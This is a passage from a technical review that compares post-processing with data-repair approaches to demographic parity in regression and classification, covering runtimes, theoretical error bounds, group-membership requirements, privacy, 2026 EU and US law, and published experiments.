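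Post-processing does not repair the outcomes, so validation uses Y throughout. Using ten-fold cross-validation, Chzhen and colleagues shortlisted every setting whose mean squared error was at most 10% above the lowest, then chose the one with the smallest KS distance. This rule makes sense for methods whose disparity varies with their settings. But after full post-processing, every candidate should be close to parity, and small differences in KS distance may be due to chance. The rule could then accept up to 10% more squared error for no real gain in fairness. A practitioner who uses full post-processing can instead choose the setting with the lowest error after adjustment and check that the remaining disparity is acceptable.

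### Computing time

Xu and Strohmer timed their affine repair against the post-processing method of Chzhen and colleagues on a 2019 MacBook Pro. The law-school experiment used 18,408 training and 2,046 test records, and the crime experiment used 997 of each. The table gives total times in seconds for one round of training and testing.

| Data and model | No adjustment | Affine pre-processing | Post-processing |
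|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, linear regression | About 0 | 0.82 | 6,380.61 |
| Law school, neural network | 105.74 | 106.55 | 6,457.10 |
| Crime, linear regression | About 0 | 3.71 | 78.21 |
| Crime, neural network | 6.57 | 10.28 | 84.89 |

With linear regression, pre-processing was about 7,800 times as fast as post-processing on the law-school data and 21 times as fast on the crime data. But the post-processing times are hard to reconcile with the algorithm that Chzhen and colleagues describe. For N records, its one-off sort takes on the order of N log N steps, and each later search takes on the order of log N. With 18,408 records, that is roughly 260,000 comparisons for the sort and about 14 for each search, which a laptop should finish in well under a second.

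The measured time comes to about 3.1 seconds per test person on the law-school data and 0.08 seconds on the crime data. That is a 40-fold increase for 18 times as many training records, whereas searching a sorted list would take only about 40% longer on the larger data set. This suggests that the code Xu and Strohmer timed reprocesses the whole data set for every prediction. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to the implementation rather than to post-processing itself.

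The comparison also changes two things at once, because it compares an affine method applied before training with an exact method applied after it. Xu and Strohmer also have an affine version of post-processing, but they don't include it in their table of timings. For a single outcome, that version needs only the mean and variance of each group's predictions. Affine pre-processing uses covariance matrices of all the features, which probably explains why it took longer on the crime data, with 97 features, than on the much larger law-school data, with nine.

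Xu and Strohmer use the same timings to estimate how long tuning takes. To compare linear regression with a neural network on the law-school data over N rounds, they calculate about 0.81 + 104.2N seconds for pre-processing and 12,838N seconds for post-processing. Ten rounds would take 17 minutes with pre-processing and almost 36 hours with post-processing. If each adjustment took one second, which is more than enough for a sort of this size, the ten-round total for post-processing would fall to 18 minutes.

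When t must also be tuned, the advantage shifts to post-processing. Testing ten network settings at 50 values of t requires 500 training runs with pre-processing, which take more than 14 hours at the measured speed. Post-processing requires ten training runs, which take about 18 minutes, followed by adjustments that take little compute.

### Whether ordinary model selection is enough

Post-processing would be easier still if a practitioner could choose the best ordinary model and adjust only that one. Fukuchi found that post-processing an optimal ordinary method can be optimal for fair regression, which supports this approach.

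Let R(n) be the smallest worst-case squared error, over a class of populations, that ordinary regression can achieve with n records from one group, and R_fair(n) the corresponding error for fair regression, measured from the best fair predictor. Fukuchi's bounds are

R(n) ≤ R_fair(n) ≤ C[K² Σ p_z R(n_z) + (ñ/ln ñ)^(−α/(α+β))].

Here C is a constant, n_z is the number of records from group z, and K limits how much the transport maps can stretch or compress predictions. The last term is the error in estimating those maps. The exponent depends on how quickly simple functions approximate them (α) and how quickly the set of such functions grows (β). The sample size ñ is the smallest n_z/p_z, which equals n if the groups appear in proportion to their population shares.

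The lower bound holds because the groups may be identical. In that case, the best ordinary predictor already satisfies parity, so a fair method that learned faster than R(n) would also be an ordinary method that learned faster than R(n). The bound applies to every method that approaches parity as the amount of data grows, including training on repaired data.

The upper bound matches it when ordinary regression is the harder task, which is common with many features. The standard rate for the squared error is n^(−2/7) for a twice-differentiable function of ten features, and n^(−4/5) for an equally smooth transport map, which has only one input. With n = 10,000 records, these rates give 0.07 and 0.0006, ignoring constants and logarithms. Improving the ordinary regression would then reduce the error far more than improving the estimates of the maps.

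Besides the limit K on the transport maps, the result depends on several conditions:

- The class of populations allows any of its feature distributions to occur with any of its outcome distributions, and allows the groups to swap places. This is the exact form of the assumption that nobody knows in advance how the groups differ.
- If two regression functions are possible for a group, so is any weighted average of them.
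- The conditional expectation has a density in each group.
- The variance of any smooth function of the predictions is at most a constant times its average squared slope. This excludes predictions that form clusters with gaps between them, because a function could change in the gap without adding to the average slope.
- One half of the records trains the ordinary model and the other half estimates the maps.

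Fukuchi points out that the error bound for the sorted-list method of Chzhen and colleagues cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/2) and requires stronger assumptions about the base model. His faster rates require a different estimator of the maps, which minimises over a constrained set of convex functions and, he acknowledges, may be hard to compute. Replacing the constraint with a penalty would be more practical, but he leaves the convergence rate of that version to future work.

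A worst-case rate also doesn't guarantee that the candidate with the lowest ordinary error will give the best fair predictions on a particular data set. In the running example, the transport maps multiply errors by 1.5 in group A and 0.75 in group B, so they multiply squared errors by 2.25 in A and 0.5625 in B. Suppose one candidate has a squared error of 0.2 in both groups, measured from the conditional expectation, and another has 0.05 in A and 0.39 in B. The first candidate is better before adjustment, with an average of 0.20 against 0.22, but applying the true maps to both makes it worse, with 0.28 against 0.17. Since sorting takes little computation, a practitioner can adjust every candidate on a shortlist and compare the adjusted predictions on held-out outcomes.

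## Who needs to know group membership, and when

Adjusting a shortlist of models takes little computing time, but the rank formula requires knowing each person's group. An employer has to know whether to rank a new applicant among the women or the men. Xu and Strohmer object that post-processing therefore keeps sensitive information attached to the records until the last step, where it may leak. Their own method also needs this information, but a different organisation can hold it.

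### Where each approach uses Z

Post-processing can use group membership, Z, at three points. The base model may take Z as an input, since the barycenter theorem concerns E(Y|X,Z). The practitioner also needs to know Z for everyone in the sample used to compute the ranks, and later for each new person. Chzhen and colleagues state this last requirement in the conclusion of their 2020 paper and leave the case without Z to future work. Generali Lince and colleagues still make the same assumption in 2026.

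Computing a fair representation for a new person also requires Z, because the feature map T_x(x,z) differs between groups. In the running example, someone with x = 1 has a repaired feature X~ of 2.5 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The repair map of Sohn and colleagues likewise takes the sensitive attribute as an input.

| Step | Post-processing | Fair representation |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the maps | Z for a sample of people, no outcomes | Z for all training records, with outcomes |
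| Train the model | Z optional | No Z |
| Predict for a new person | Whoever adjusts the prediction needs Z | Whoever repairs the features needs Z |

Skipping the repair for new people's data breaks parity. In the running example, a model trained on the repaired data predicts X~ + 0.5. If a user enters raw features instead, the predictions average 0.5 in group A and 2.5 in group B. The KS distance is then 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the unadjusted predictions. A user who checks only accuracy won't notice the mistake, because entering raw features adds only 0.25 to the mean squared error, while parity adds 2.5.

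A fair representation has a practical advantage: model developers never have to handle Z. A data holder, such as a bank's compliance department, can repair the records and pass on only X~. Sohn and colleagues assume a similar arrangement. But after releasing the training data, the holder must also repair the features of every later applicant.

Post-processing allows a similar division of labour. A developer can train a model on X and send its predictions to the data holder, who applies the rank formula and returns the results. The holder then needs one number per person instead of all the features. This may reduce accuracy, because the optimal rule starts from E(Y|X,Z) and the developer can estimate only E(Y|X).

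Both approaches give different predictions to people who have the same features but belong to different groups. Someone with x = 1 receives a prediction of 3 in group A and 0.75 in group B, whether the adjustment comes before or after training. A model that never receives group membership, Z, can therefore still treat people differently because of it.

### When one model's output feeds another

Xu and Strohmer use an example of two organisations to illustrate the difficulty of sharing adjusted predictions. The first trains a model, post-processes its predictions and passes them to the second, which uses them as inputs to its own model. The first wants to keep Z from the second.

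This works if the second organisation uses no other inputs, because the adjusted prediction is then a fair representation with a single feature.

The second organisation usually adds its own features. Suppose a credit bureau supplies a score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among both women and men. A lender adds income, which has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups but averages 0 among women and 1 among men. Income and score are normally distributed and independent within each group. If the lender's model adds the two, its predictions average 0 for women and 1 for men, and the KS distance between the groups' predictions is 0.28. Although the bureau's score satisfies parity, the lender's predictions do not, and the lender needs group membership, Z, to correct them.

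The second model can even undo the first adjustment. In the running example, an adjusted prediction of 3 corresponds to an original prediction of 1 in group A and 5 in group B. If the added features reveal the group, a flexible model trained on the original outcomes will learn to predict 1 and 5 again, which restores the full KS distance of 0.71. Xu and Strohmer conclude that the first organisation's adjustment is meaningless if the second organisation still needs access to Z.

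Repaired data solve this problem if the repair covers every feature that either organisation uses. The first model's output is then a function of X~, and so is any second model that combines this output with other repaired features. Parity therefore holds however many models are chained together.

But a lender who adds raw income to repaired data faces the same problem as before. Repairing income separately may not help, since two columns that are each independent of Z can still reveal it together. A lender who holds Z could repair income among people with the same score, which would make the score and the repaired income jointly independent of Z. The example is therefore a reason to repair all the features together, which requires one party to hold all the data. Departments of one bank can arrange this much more easily than a bureau and a lender that keep separate records.

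### What repaired data hide

Xu and Strohmer also argue that repair protects privacy, because someone who obtains leaked repaired data can learn only as much about Z as the chosen degree of repair leaves in. For the affine repair, however, this is guaranteed only against methods that use nothing but means and covariances, and an attacker can use any method. Such protection can be very weak, since TabPFN recovered the sensitive attribute perfectly after correlation removal, a different linear correction.

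Even when X~ is fully independent of Z, the repair hides group membership only from people who have nothing but the repaired features. In the running example, every record in group A satisfies X~ = 1 + 1.5x, and every record in group B satisfies X~ = 0.75x − 0.5. These lines cross only at x = −2, so anyone who has both the original and repaired versions of a record can work out the person's group unless x = −2. A lender may well have both if it already knows an applicant's income and receives a repaired version from a data holder. Post-processing has the same weakness if someone obtains both the original and the adjusted predictions.

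The repaired outcomes can also reveal Z. Suppose outcomes in the running example are normally distributed around their conditional expectation with a variance of 1. The outcome maps raise the standard deviation to 1.5 in group A and lower it to 0.75 in group B. A training record whose repaired outcome differs by 2 from the prediction X~ + 0.5 then has an 88% chance of belonging to group A. The stronger repair of the pair (X~, Y~) would prevent this.

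Making repaired data independent of group membership (Z) does not hide other personal information, because the feature maps are reversible. Repaired records therefore need as much protection as the originals.

### Differentially private post-processing

The private post-processing method of Xian and colleagues protects a different group, the people in the sample used to fit the adjustment. It satisfies differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. Replacing one record in the sample can multiply the probability of any set of results by at most e^ε, which is about 2.72 when ε = 1. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection.

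In a sample of n people, replacing one person changes the share of people in at most two combinations of group and prediction bin, each by 1/n. The method adds noise to these shares with an average size of 2/(nε), which equals two people per bin when ε = 1. This hardly matters in a bin with 400 people, but it can badly distort the distribution of a minority of 100 people spread over 20 bins, with an average of five in each. Noise can also make the cumulative shares fall where they should rise, so the algorithm fits a non-decreasing curve to them before computing the barycenter.

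Differential privacy rules out a strict guarantee of parity on the sample. Xian and colleagues cite proofs by Cummings and colleagues and by Agarwal that, in general, only constant predictors make both guarantees possible. A predictor that is fair on one sample may be unfair on another that differs by a single record. A private algorithm that can produce this predictor from the first sample must also have some chance of producing it from the second. Private methods therefore guarantee approximate parity with high probability.

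Even with this protection, the method needs group membership (Z) at prediction because it uses a separate map for each group. The protection covers only the adjustment, so the base model needs its own private training. A fair representation can keep Z from the model's developers, but it does not limit what the published maps reveal about any one person in the sample.

### Predicting without Z

Many organisations do not know the group of a new person or may not use it. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* derives the best fair regression for this case when there are two groups. The prediction depends on two quantities, E(Y|X) and

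Δ(x) = P(Z = 1|X = x)/p₁ − P(Z = 2|X = x)/p₂,

apart from a constant factor. Δ is positive when the features are more typical of group 1 and negative when they are more typical of group 2. The rule therefore replaces Z with an estimate of it. People whose features are equally typical of both groups keep their unadjusted prediction.

This can make predictions depend on features unrelated to the outcome. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan. Strong applicants repay in 80% of cases and weak applicants in 40%. Some applicants use a payment app that is more popular among women but unrelated to repayment.

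| Applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, use the app | 15 | 20 |
| Strong, do not use it | 45 | 20 |
| Weak, use the app | 10 | 30 |
| Weak, do not use it | 30 | 30 |

Without a fairness requirement, the lender approves all strong applicants, 60 men and 40 women. A lender who knows each applicant's sex can reach parity by also approving 20 weak women. Each of these approvals lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2, so the lender can expect 4 fewer correct decisions out of 200. A lender who does not know applicants' sex can best reach parity by also approving every weak applicant who uses the app. This adds 10 men and 30 women, which brings the approval rate to 70% in both groups but doubles the expected loss to 8 correct decisions.

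The second rule also treats weak applicants differently based on an irrelevant habit. Thirty weak women get no loan because they don't use the app, while ten weak men benefit from a rule meant to help women. The lender would still prefer app users even if they were slightly less likely to repay, so the rule can rank a less likely repayer above a more likely one in the same group.

The paper proves that every fair rule that doesn't use Z must tie or reverse some people in the same group whom the unadjusted predictions rank differently. The proof assumes that the unadjusted predictions violate parity and that features never reveal anyone's group with certainty. If a fair rule kept every difference in rank within each group, a person's fair prediction and group would determine their unadjusted prediction. Because the same features occur in both groups, this correspondence would be the same in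 both. The unadjusted predictions would therefore be a function of the fair ones and would satisfy parity too, which contradicts the first assumption.

The same limit applies to any fair representation that repairs new people's features without using Z, because a model trained on it also predicts from X alone. Xu and Strohmer's answer to the self-fulfilling prophecy therefore cannot be used in these cases.

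A lender without Z may also be unable to compute fair scores once and choose the cut-off later, because the best fair classifier may accept someone under a strict standard whom it rejected under a laxer one. The paper shows that cut-offs on the fair regression give the best decisions at every level of strictness only if such reversals never occur.

The 2024 algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues works for any number of groups. It uses one model to predict the outcome from X and another to estimate the probability that a person with those features belongs to each group. Training the second model requires Z, but the adjustment that follows needs only the groups' population shares and a supply of unlabelled features:

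1. Restrict the predictions to a grid of evenly spaced values.
2. Require each value to be about equally common in every group, using the estimated group probabilities.
3. Learn a bonus or penalty for each combination of grid value and group that satisfies this requirement at the lowest squared error.
4. For a new person, score each grid value by its closeness to the unadjusted prediction and by the bonuses and penalties, weighted by the person's group probabilities. Then draw a value at random, with higher scores more likely.

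A finer grid allows more accurate predictions but adds constraints. For 10,000 unlabelled records, the recommended grid under the theory has 201 values. The random draw makes the optimisation easier, but it may give two people with identical features different predictions.

The larger loss is the guarantee of parity whatever the base model. Here the bound on unfairness includes the error in the estimated group probabilities, divided by each group's share of the population. A typical error of 0.05 adds 0.14 to the bound when there are two groups of equal size, but 0.50 when one of them makes up only 10% of the population. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small minorities, and a practitioner needs a test sample that includes Z to check whether the predictions are fair.

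### The legal position in late 2026

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI added Article 4a to the AI Act, allowing organisations to process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by late July 2026. According to the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 4a is one of two exceptions to the principle that the Act leaves EU data-protection law unchanged.

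DLA Piper explains that providers of high-risk AI systems may process such data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively. Under these conditions, fitting transport maps on a sample seems easier to justify than asking every new applicant for their ethnic origin. A provider that asks every applicant may have to explain why a method that needs Z only for training and testing would not be enough.

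US law restricts the use of protected traits in the decision itself. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other traits. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the regulation that implements the Act in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule effectively ends liability under the Act for disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected traits to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes.

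The CFPB's Regulation B rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, weakens the legal reason for US lenders to seek parity, but a lender who scores women and men by different formulas still risks a claim of direct discrimination. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* reports that a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule.

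US hiring law is more explicit. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, forbids employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a model's prediction counts as such a test, the rank formula appears to be this kind of adjustment. Repairing the features first may not avoid the problem, because applicants with identical qualifications still receive different predictions depending on their group. Methods that don't use Z at prediction rely on an estimate of the trait instead, and a court might not accept the distinction.

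## What experiments comparing the approaches have found

In theory, repairing the data and adjusting the predictions can both produce the best fair predictions under squared loss. In practice, how close each comes depends on the model, the data and the quality of the estimates. Published experiments have had mixed results, partly because researchers used different fairness criteria and compared different methods.

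### Affine repair against exact post-processing

Xu and Strohmer compared the two approaches on two regression tasks, predicting grades in the law-school data and crime rates in the crime data. They grouped students as white or non-white, and communities by whether more than 30% of residents are black.

On each data set they trained a linear regression and a neural network, and compared five treatments:

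- no adjustment;
- deleting Z;
- the affine repair of features and outcomes before training;
- an affine map of the trained model's predictions to the barycenter;
- the exact rank formula of Chzhen and colleagues.

Each experiment was run five times, and mean squared error and the KS distance were measured on test records. The affine repair and the exact formula performed almost equally well, and which one did better depended on both the model and the data.

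| Data | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Law school | Affine repair slightly ahead | Exact post-processing slightly ahead |
| Crime | Exact post-processing slightly ahead | Affine repair slightly ahead |

Xu and Strohmer plot these results and call the margins narrow, but they do not tabulate the errors. Chance could explain margins this narrow. Each crime test set has 997 communities. If a fifth of them belonged to the smaller group, two samples from the same distribution would still show a KS distance of about 0.07.

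The exact formula should have an advantage when the groups' predictions differ in shape, because an affine map matches only means and spreads. Xu and Strohmer suggest that it sometimes performed worse because its maps fit the training data too closely. This is plausible for the neural network on the crime data, which had 97 features and only 997 training records. A flexible network's predictions can be distributed differently for its training records than for new communities, in which case maps fitted to the training predictions will not suit the new ones. But the algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues could avoid this problem by finding ranks from unlabelled records that the network has never seen. Overfitting is also a weak explanation for the law-school result with linear regression, because that model had only nine features and 18,408 training records.

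Comparing the two affine methods is more informative about timing, because they use the same kind of map and differ mainly in when they apply it. They performed similarly on the law-school data and in a harder test on the crime data, with 87 features and 11 outcomes, including house prices, rents and the number of vacant homes. In that harder test, deleting Z removed almost none of the disparity. These results suggest that the choice of stage matters little for accuracy when the type of map stays the same, at least for linear regression and a small network.

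### Affine repair against older repairs

Xu and Strohmer's classification tests compared the affine repair with the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues and the randomised replacement of records by Calmon and colleagues, but not with any post-processing method. They used logistic regression and random forests to predict high incomes in the Adult census data, with gender as Z, and violent reoffending in the COMPAS data, with race as Z.

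They measured accuracy by AUC, and disparity by dividing the higher of the two groups' rates of positive predictions by the lower and subtracting 1. If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 20% of women, the disparity is 0.5.

The affine repair brought this disparity close to zero with both models on both data sets, while AUC stayed relatively high. It beat the method of Calmon and colleagues on both measures. The prototype method came close to the curve that the affine repair traces as the fraction t varies, so the two were about equally good at the level of disparity the prototype method reached. Xu and Strohmer object that users of the prototype method cannot know in advance where on the curve the result will fall.

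The Adult test was easy because its only inputs were age, years of education and gender, and deleting gender already reduced the disparity considerably. Kamiran and Calders found no such benefit from deleting sex from census records, probably because fuller records contain stronger proxies for it, such as marital status. On COMPAS, deleting race made little difference, so most of the disparity remained for the repair to remove.

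Both data sets also have weaknesses. Adult dates from 1994. Xu and Strohmer list 162,805 records for it, exactly five times the 32,561 in its usual training file, so they probably counted each record once per round of testing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid COMPAS. They cite research that found severe problems in how the data were gathered, including measurement bias and features that leak the outcome.

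### Changing only the downstream model

A data publisher needs to know how much fairness and accuracy vary when users train different models on the same data. Sohn and colleagues tested this with five types of model on the Adult dataset and two newer sets of US survey records. The newer sets are used to predict who has a job and who has public health insurance, with disability as the sensitive attribute.

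The table gives AUC followed by the KS distance before any repair. Sohn and colleagues add up each group's KS distance from the whole population. With two groups, this sum equals the ordinary KS distance between them.

| Model | Adult | Employment | Public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | .927, .347 | .889, .392 | .760, .550 |
| Support vector machine | .907, .336 | .883, .406 | .749, .545 |
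| Random forest | .891, .308 | .862, .340 | .727, .434 |
| Neural network | .879, .349 | .878, .367 | .725, .483 |
| Nearest neighbours | .861, .310 | .849, .334 | .702, .413 |

On the insurance task, switching from nearest neighbours to boosted trees raised AUC by 0.058 but increased the KS distance by 0.137. The more accurate models also tended to have larger disparities on the employment task.

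A perfect repair would remove these differences by bringing every model's KS distance to zero. The repair by Sohn and colleagues targets the predictions of one neural network and limits how far the features may move. The next table shows results on the insurance task under three such limits, with the original outcomes kept. The last column is the standard deviation of the KS distance across the five models, and its first entry is calculated from the averages in the previous table.

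| Permitted change to features | Neural network AUC | Random forest AUC | Spread of KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .725 | .727 | .06 |
| Small | .715 | .731 | .050 |
| Medium | .674 | .706 | .123 |
| Large | .658 | .678 | .054 |

The medium repair roughly doubled the differences in KS distance between models, so a user's result depended more on the choice of model. Boosted trees caused much of this, since the spread fell substantially without them. They violate the Lipschitz condition in Sohn and colleagues' theory, but so do random forests, so the violation may not fully explain their effect.

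The results were more favourable on another measure, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions divided by the overall rate. Its spread across models fell from about 0.56 before the repair to 0.29 under the small and medium repairs and 0.13 under the large one. Much of the original spread came from nearest neighbours, whose gap was 2.3 times its overall rate. Because the results depend on the measure, a publisher who promises users similar fairness from different models has to say which measure it means.

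Changing the outcomes as well made the models more alike. Under the medium repair, the spread of the KS distance fell from 0.123 to 0.087, and the neural network's AUC rose from 0.674 to 0.761. But the AUC of 0.761 was measured against the altered outcomes, not the real ones.

How well the other repairs tested by Sohn and colleagues worked also depended on the model. FairRR, which randomly changes some labels, worked well with boosted trees and the support vector machine but failed with nearest neighbours. Reweighing did well with boosted trees and worse with the other models. The new method usually gave slightly better trade-offs than these repairs, but two in-processing methods did slightly better than the new method. Sohn and colleagues did not compare it with post-processing.

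They also ran a test on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task was to recognise blond hair with equalized odds between men and women. They built each repair with a standard image network, then trained a smaller network with half as many filters on the repaired images. The table shows how much each repair reduced the measured violation of equalized odds, which was 0.389 for the standard network and 0.342 for the smaller one before any repair.

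| Repair | Original network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | .207 | .231 |
| FAAP, an earlier method | .160 | −.067 |

FAAP alters images so that one fixed, already trained network treats the groups alike. It helped that network but gave a smaller one no clear benefit, since the standard error of the smaller network's result is 0.079. Sohn and colleagues retrain their network as the images change, and their improvement carried over to the smaller network, though its AUC fell from .981 to .971. The two networks share a design, however, so transferring images between them is an easier test than moving from a neural network to boosted trees.

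### Undoing an intervention before comparing it

A fairness method can look better than post-processing because it started from a more accurate model or left more disparity in place. Cruz and Hardt tried to control for both differences when comparing methods for equalized odds. Hardt also helped develop the 2016 post-processing method that they defend.

Unprocessing tests how accurate the underlying scores of a model trained for fairness are. It sets a separate cut-off on those scores for each group to maximise accuracy, with no fairness requirement. In the example by Gaucher and colleagues, the classifier that satisfies parity approves half of each group and is right in 64.7% of cases. Its scores still rank people correctly within each group, so new cut-offs that approve 16% of one group and 84% of the other restore the original accuracy of 73.5%.

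For each data set, Cruz and Hardt proceeded as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models, made up of 20 algorithms with 50 random settings each.
2. Unprocess every model on validation data and select the one with the highest accuracy.
3. Choose new cut-offs for the selected model's scores, once for each permitted violation of equalized odds, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the results on test data with all 1,000 models in their original form.

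The violation is the largest difference in approval rate between any two groups, measured among people with a positive outcome or among people with a negative one. Standard software could enforce only exact equality, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that allows looser limits. A looser limit can also remove the need for random decisions, as a tolerance of five percentage points did in one of their examples.

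Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios. Ten of the scenarios used five tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, each run once with four racial groups and once with two. These tasks had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The last scenario used a survey of medical spending with 49,075 records. In every scenario, the most accurate model, once post-processed, matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within the margin of statistical error.

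The study's two pre-processing methods, the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues and correlation removal, both gave poor trade-offs between accuracy and fairness when used alone. The prototype method could reach low disparity, but only with a steep loss of accuracy. On two of the five tasks with four groups, however, the model that Cruz and Hardt selected for post-processing was a boosted-tree model trained after correlation removal. The repair apparently improved accuracy there, although the fairness came from the new cut-offs. With 300 boosted-tree models compared on each task, a small lead may also be luck.

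These results support post-processing for classifiers on large tabular data sets, where boosted trees probably come close to the true probabilities, which would explain why the failures that Woodworth and colleagues constructed did not appear. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that smaller data sets may leave models further from the optimum, and the error margins on the medical data were wide. They did not test images or text. The two-group scenarios are also weaker evidence than one would expect from their number, because even unadjusted models had violations below 0.1 on four of the five tasks and below 0.01 on two, which left little for any method to correct.

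The study tested neither regression nor statistical parity, so it doesn't settle the choice for either. It also didn't include a barycenter repair, and therefore gives no direct evidence about Xu and Strohmer's method. The nearest counterpart for regression is Fukuchi's theoretical result.

### Three routes to the same classifier

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* gives a reason to expect small differences between the stages. Its three methods are all designed to find the same classifier, the most accurate one within a chosen limit on disparity. Suppose this classifier approves members of group z whose probability of "yes" exceeds h. Post-processing estimates these probabilities and applies the cut-off h directly.

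The pre-processing method changes how often each kind of record appears in the training data. Within group z, it multiplies the share of "yes" records by 1 − h and the share of "no" records by h. For people whose true probability is m, the probability of "yes" in the new data is

m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + (1 − m)h].

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when m exceeds h. An ordinary classifier trained on the new data therefore makes the same decisions as the fair classifier when its cut-off is 1/2. The in-processing method leaves the records unchanged and, in the loss, weights errors on "yes" records by 1 − h and errors on "no" records by h.

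In the example by Gaucher and colleagues, the fair cut-offs are 0.27 for one group and 0.73 for the other. For the first group, the method weights "yes" records by 0.73 and "no" records by 0.27, so someone whose true probability of a "yes" is 0.27 has a probability of exactly 1/2 in the weighted data. Reweighing, by Kamiran and Calders, also weights records, but it chooses the weights to equalise past outcomes rather than the new decisions.

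This kind of pre-processing lacks two advantages of a fair representation. First, the model has to use the group attribute Z, because the cut-offs apply to probabilities that depend on both features and group. Second, the right weights are unknown at the start, so the algorithm has to train a classifier, measure the disparity, change the weights and train again. A different model may need different weights, so one resampled data set will not necessarily work for every user.

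The three approaches agree exactly only if the classifier learns the true probabilities. A restricted model, such as logistic regression with too few features, can respond differently to resampled records than to a new cut-off. The paper reports that its methods compared favourably on standard data sets with existing ones, including the rank-based repair from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* and the optimal-transport post-processing of Xian and colleagues.

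### Tuning, access to Z and choice of models

The studies differ in how much tuning they allowed each side. The table covers the three whose designs are easiest to compare.

| Study | Tests both approaches | Fairness criterion | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Strohmer | Regression only | Statistical parity | One network design; 50 degrees of repair for their own methods, one for the exact formula |
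| Sohn and colleagues | No | Statistical parity and equalized odds | Three strengths for most methods, one for reweighing |
| Cruz and Hardt | Classification only | Equalized odds | 50 random settings per algorithm |

Xu and Strohmer's plots show a whole curve for the affine methods but a single point for the exact formula. Partial repair would have given the exact formula a curve too, so the plots understate what post-processing can offer. Sohn and colleagues chose the fairness weight in their own method from four values to get a good trade-off, but for most rival methods they looked for settings that covered a wide range of trade-offs. One of their summary scores rewards covering a wide range, so reweighing ranks last because it produces only one result.

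Cruz and Hardt searched most thoroughly and gave each algorithm the same number of attempts. Post-processing has no settings of its own, but it benefited from the entire search because they applied it to the best of all 1,000 models. A practitioner who trains only a few models may start from a less accurate one. The comparison is still fair in an important respect, because unprocessing takes into account the accuracy of every competing method's scores.

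The main methods in all three studies require each new person's group at prediction time, so an organisation that cannot collect this information cannot assume that the same method would perform best.

Sohn and colleagues give the most direct evidence on how a repair works with models other than the one it was built for. Cruz and Hardt paired each of their two repairs with four types of model, but neither repair guarantees full independence from Z. Xu and Strohmer's affine repair isn't built around any model. They tried it with two types of model per task, but not with boosted trees, which were the most accurate models in the other two studies.
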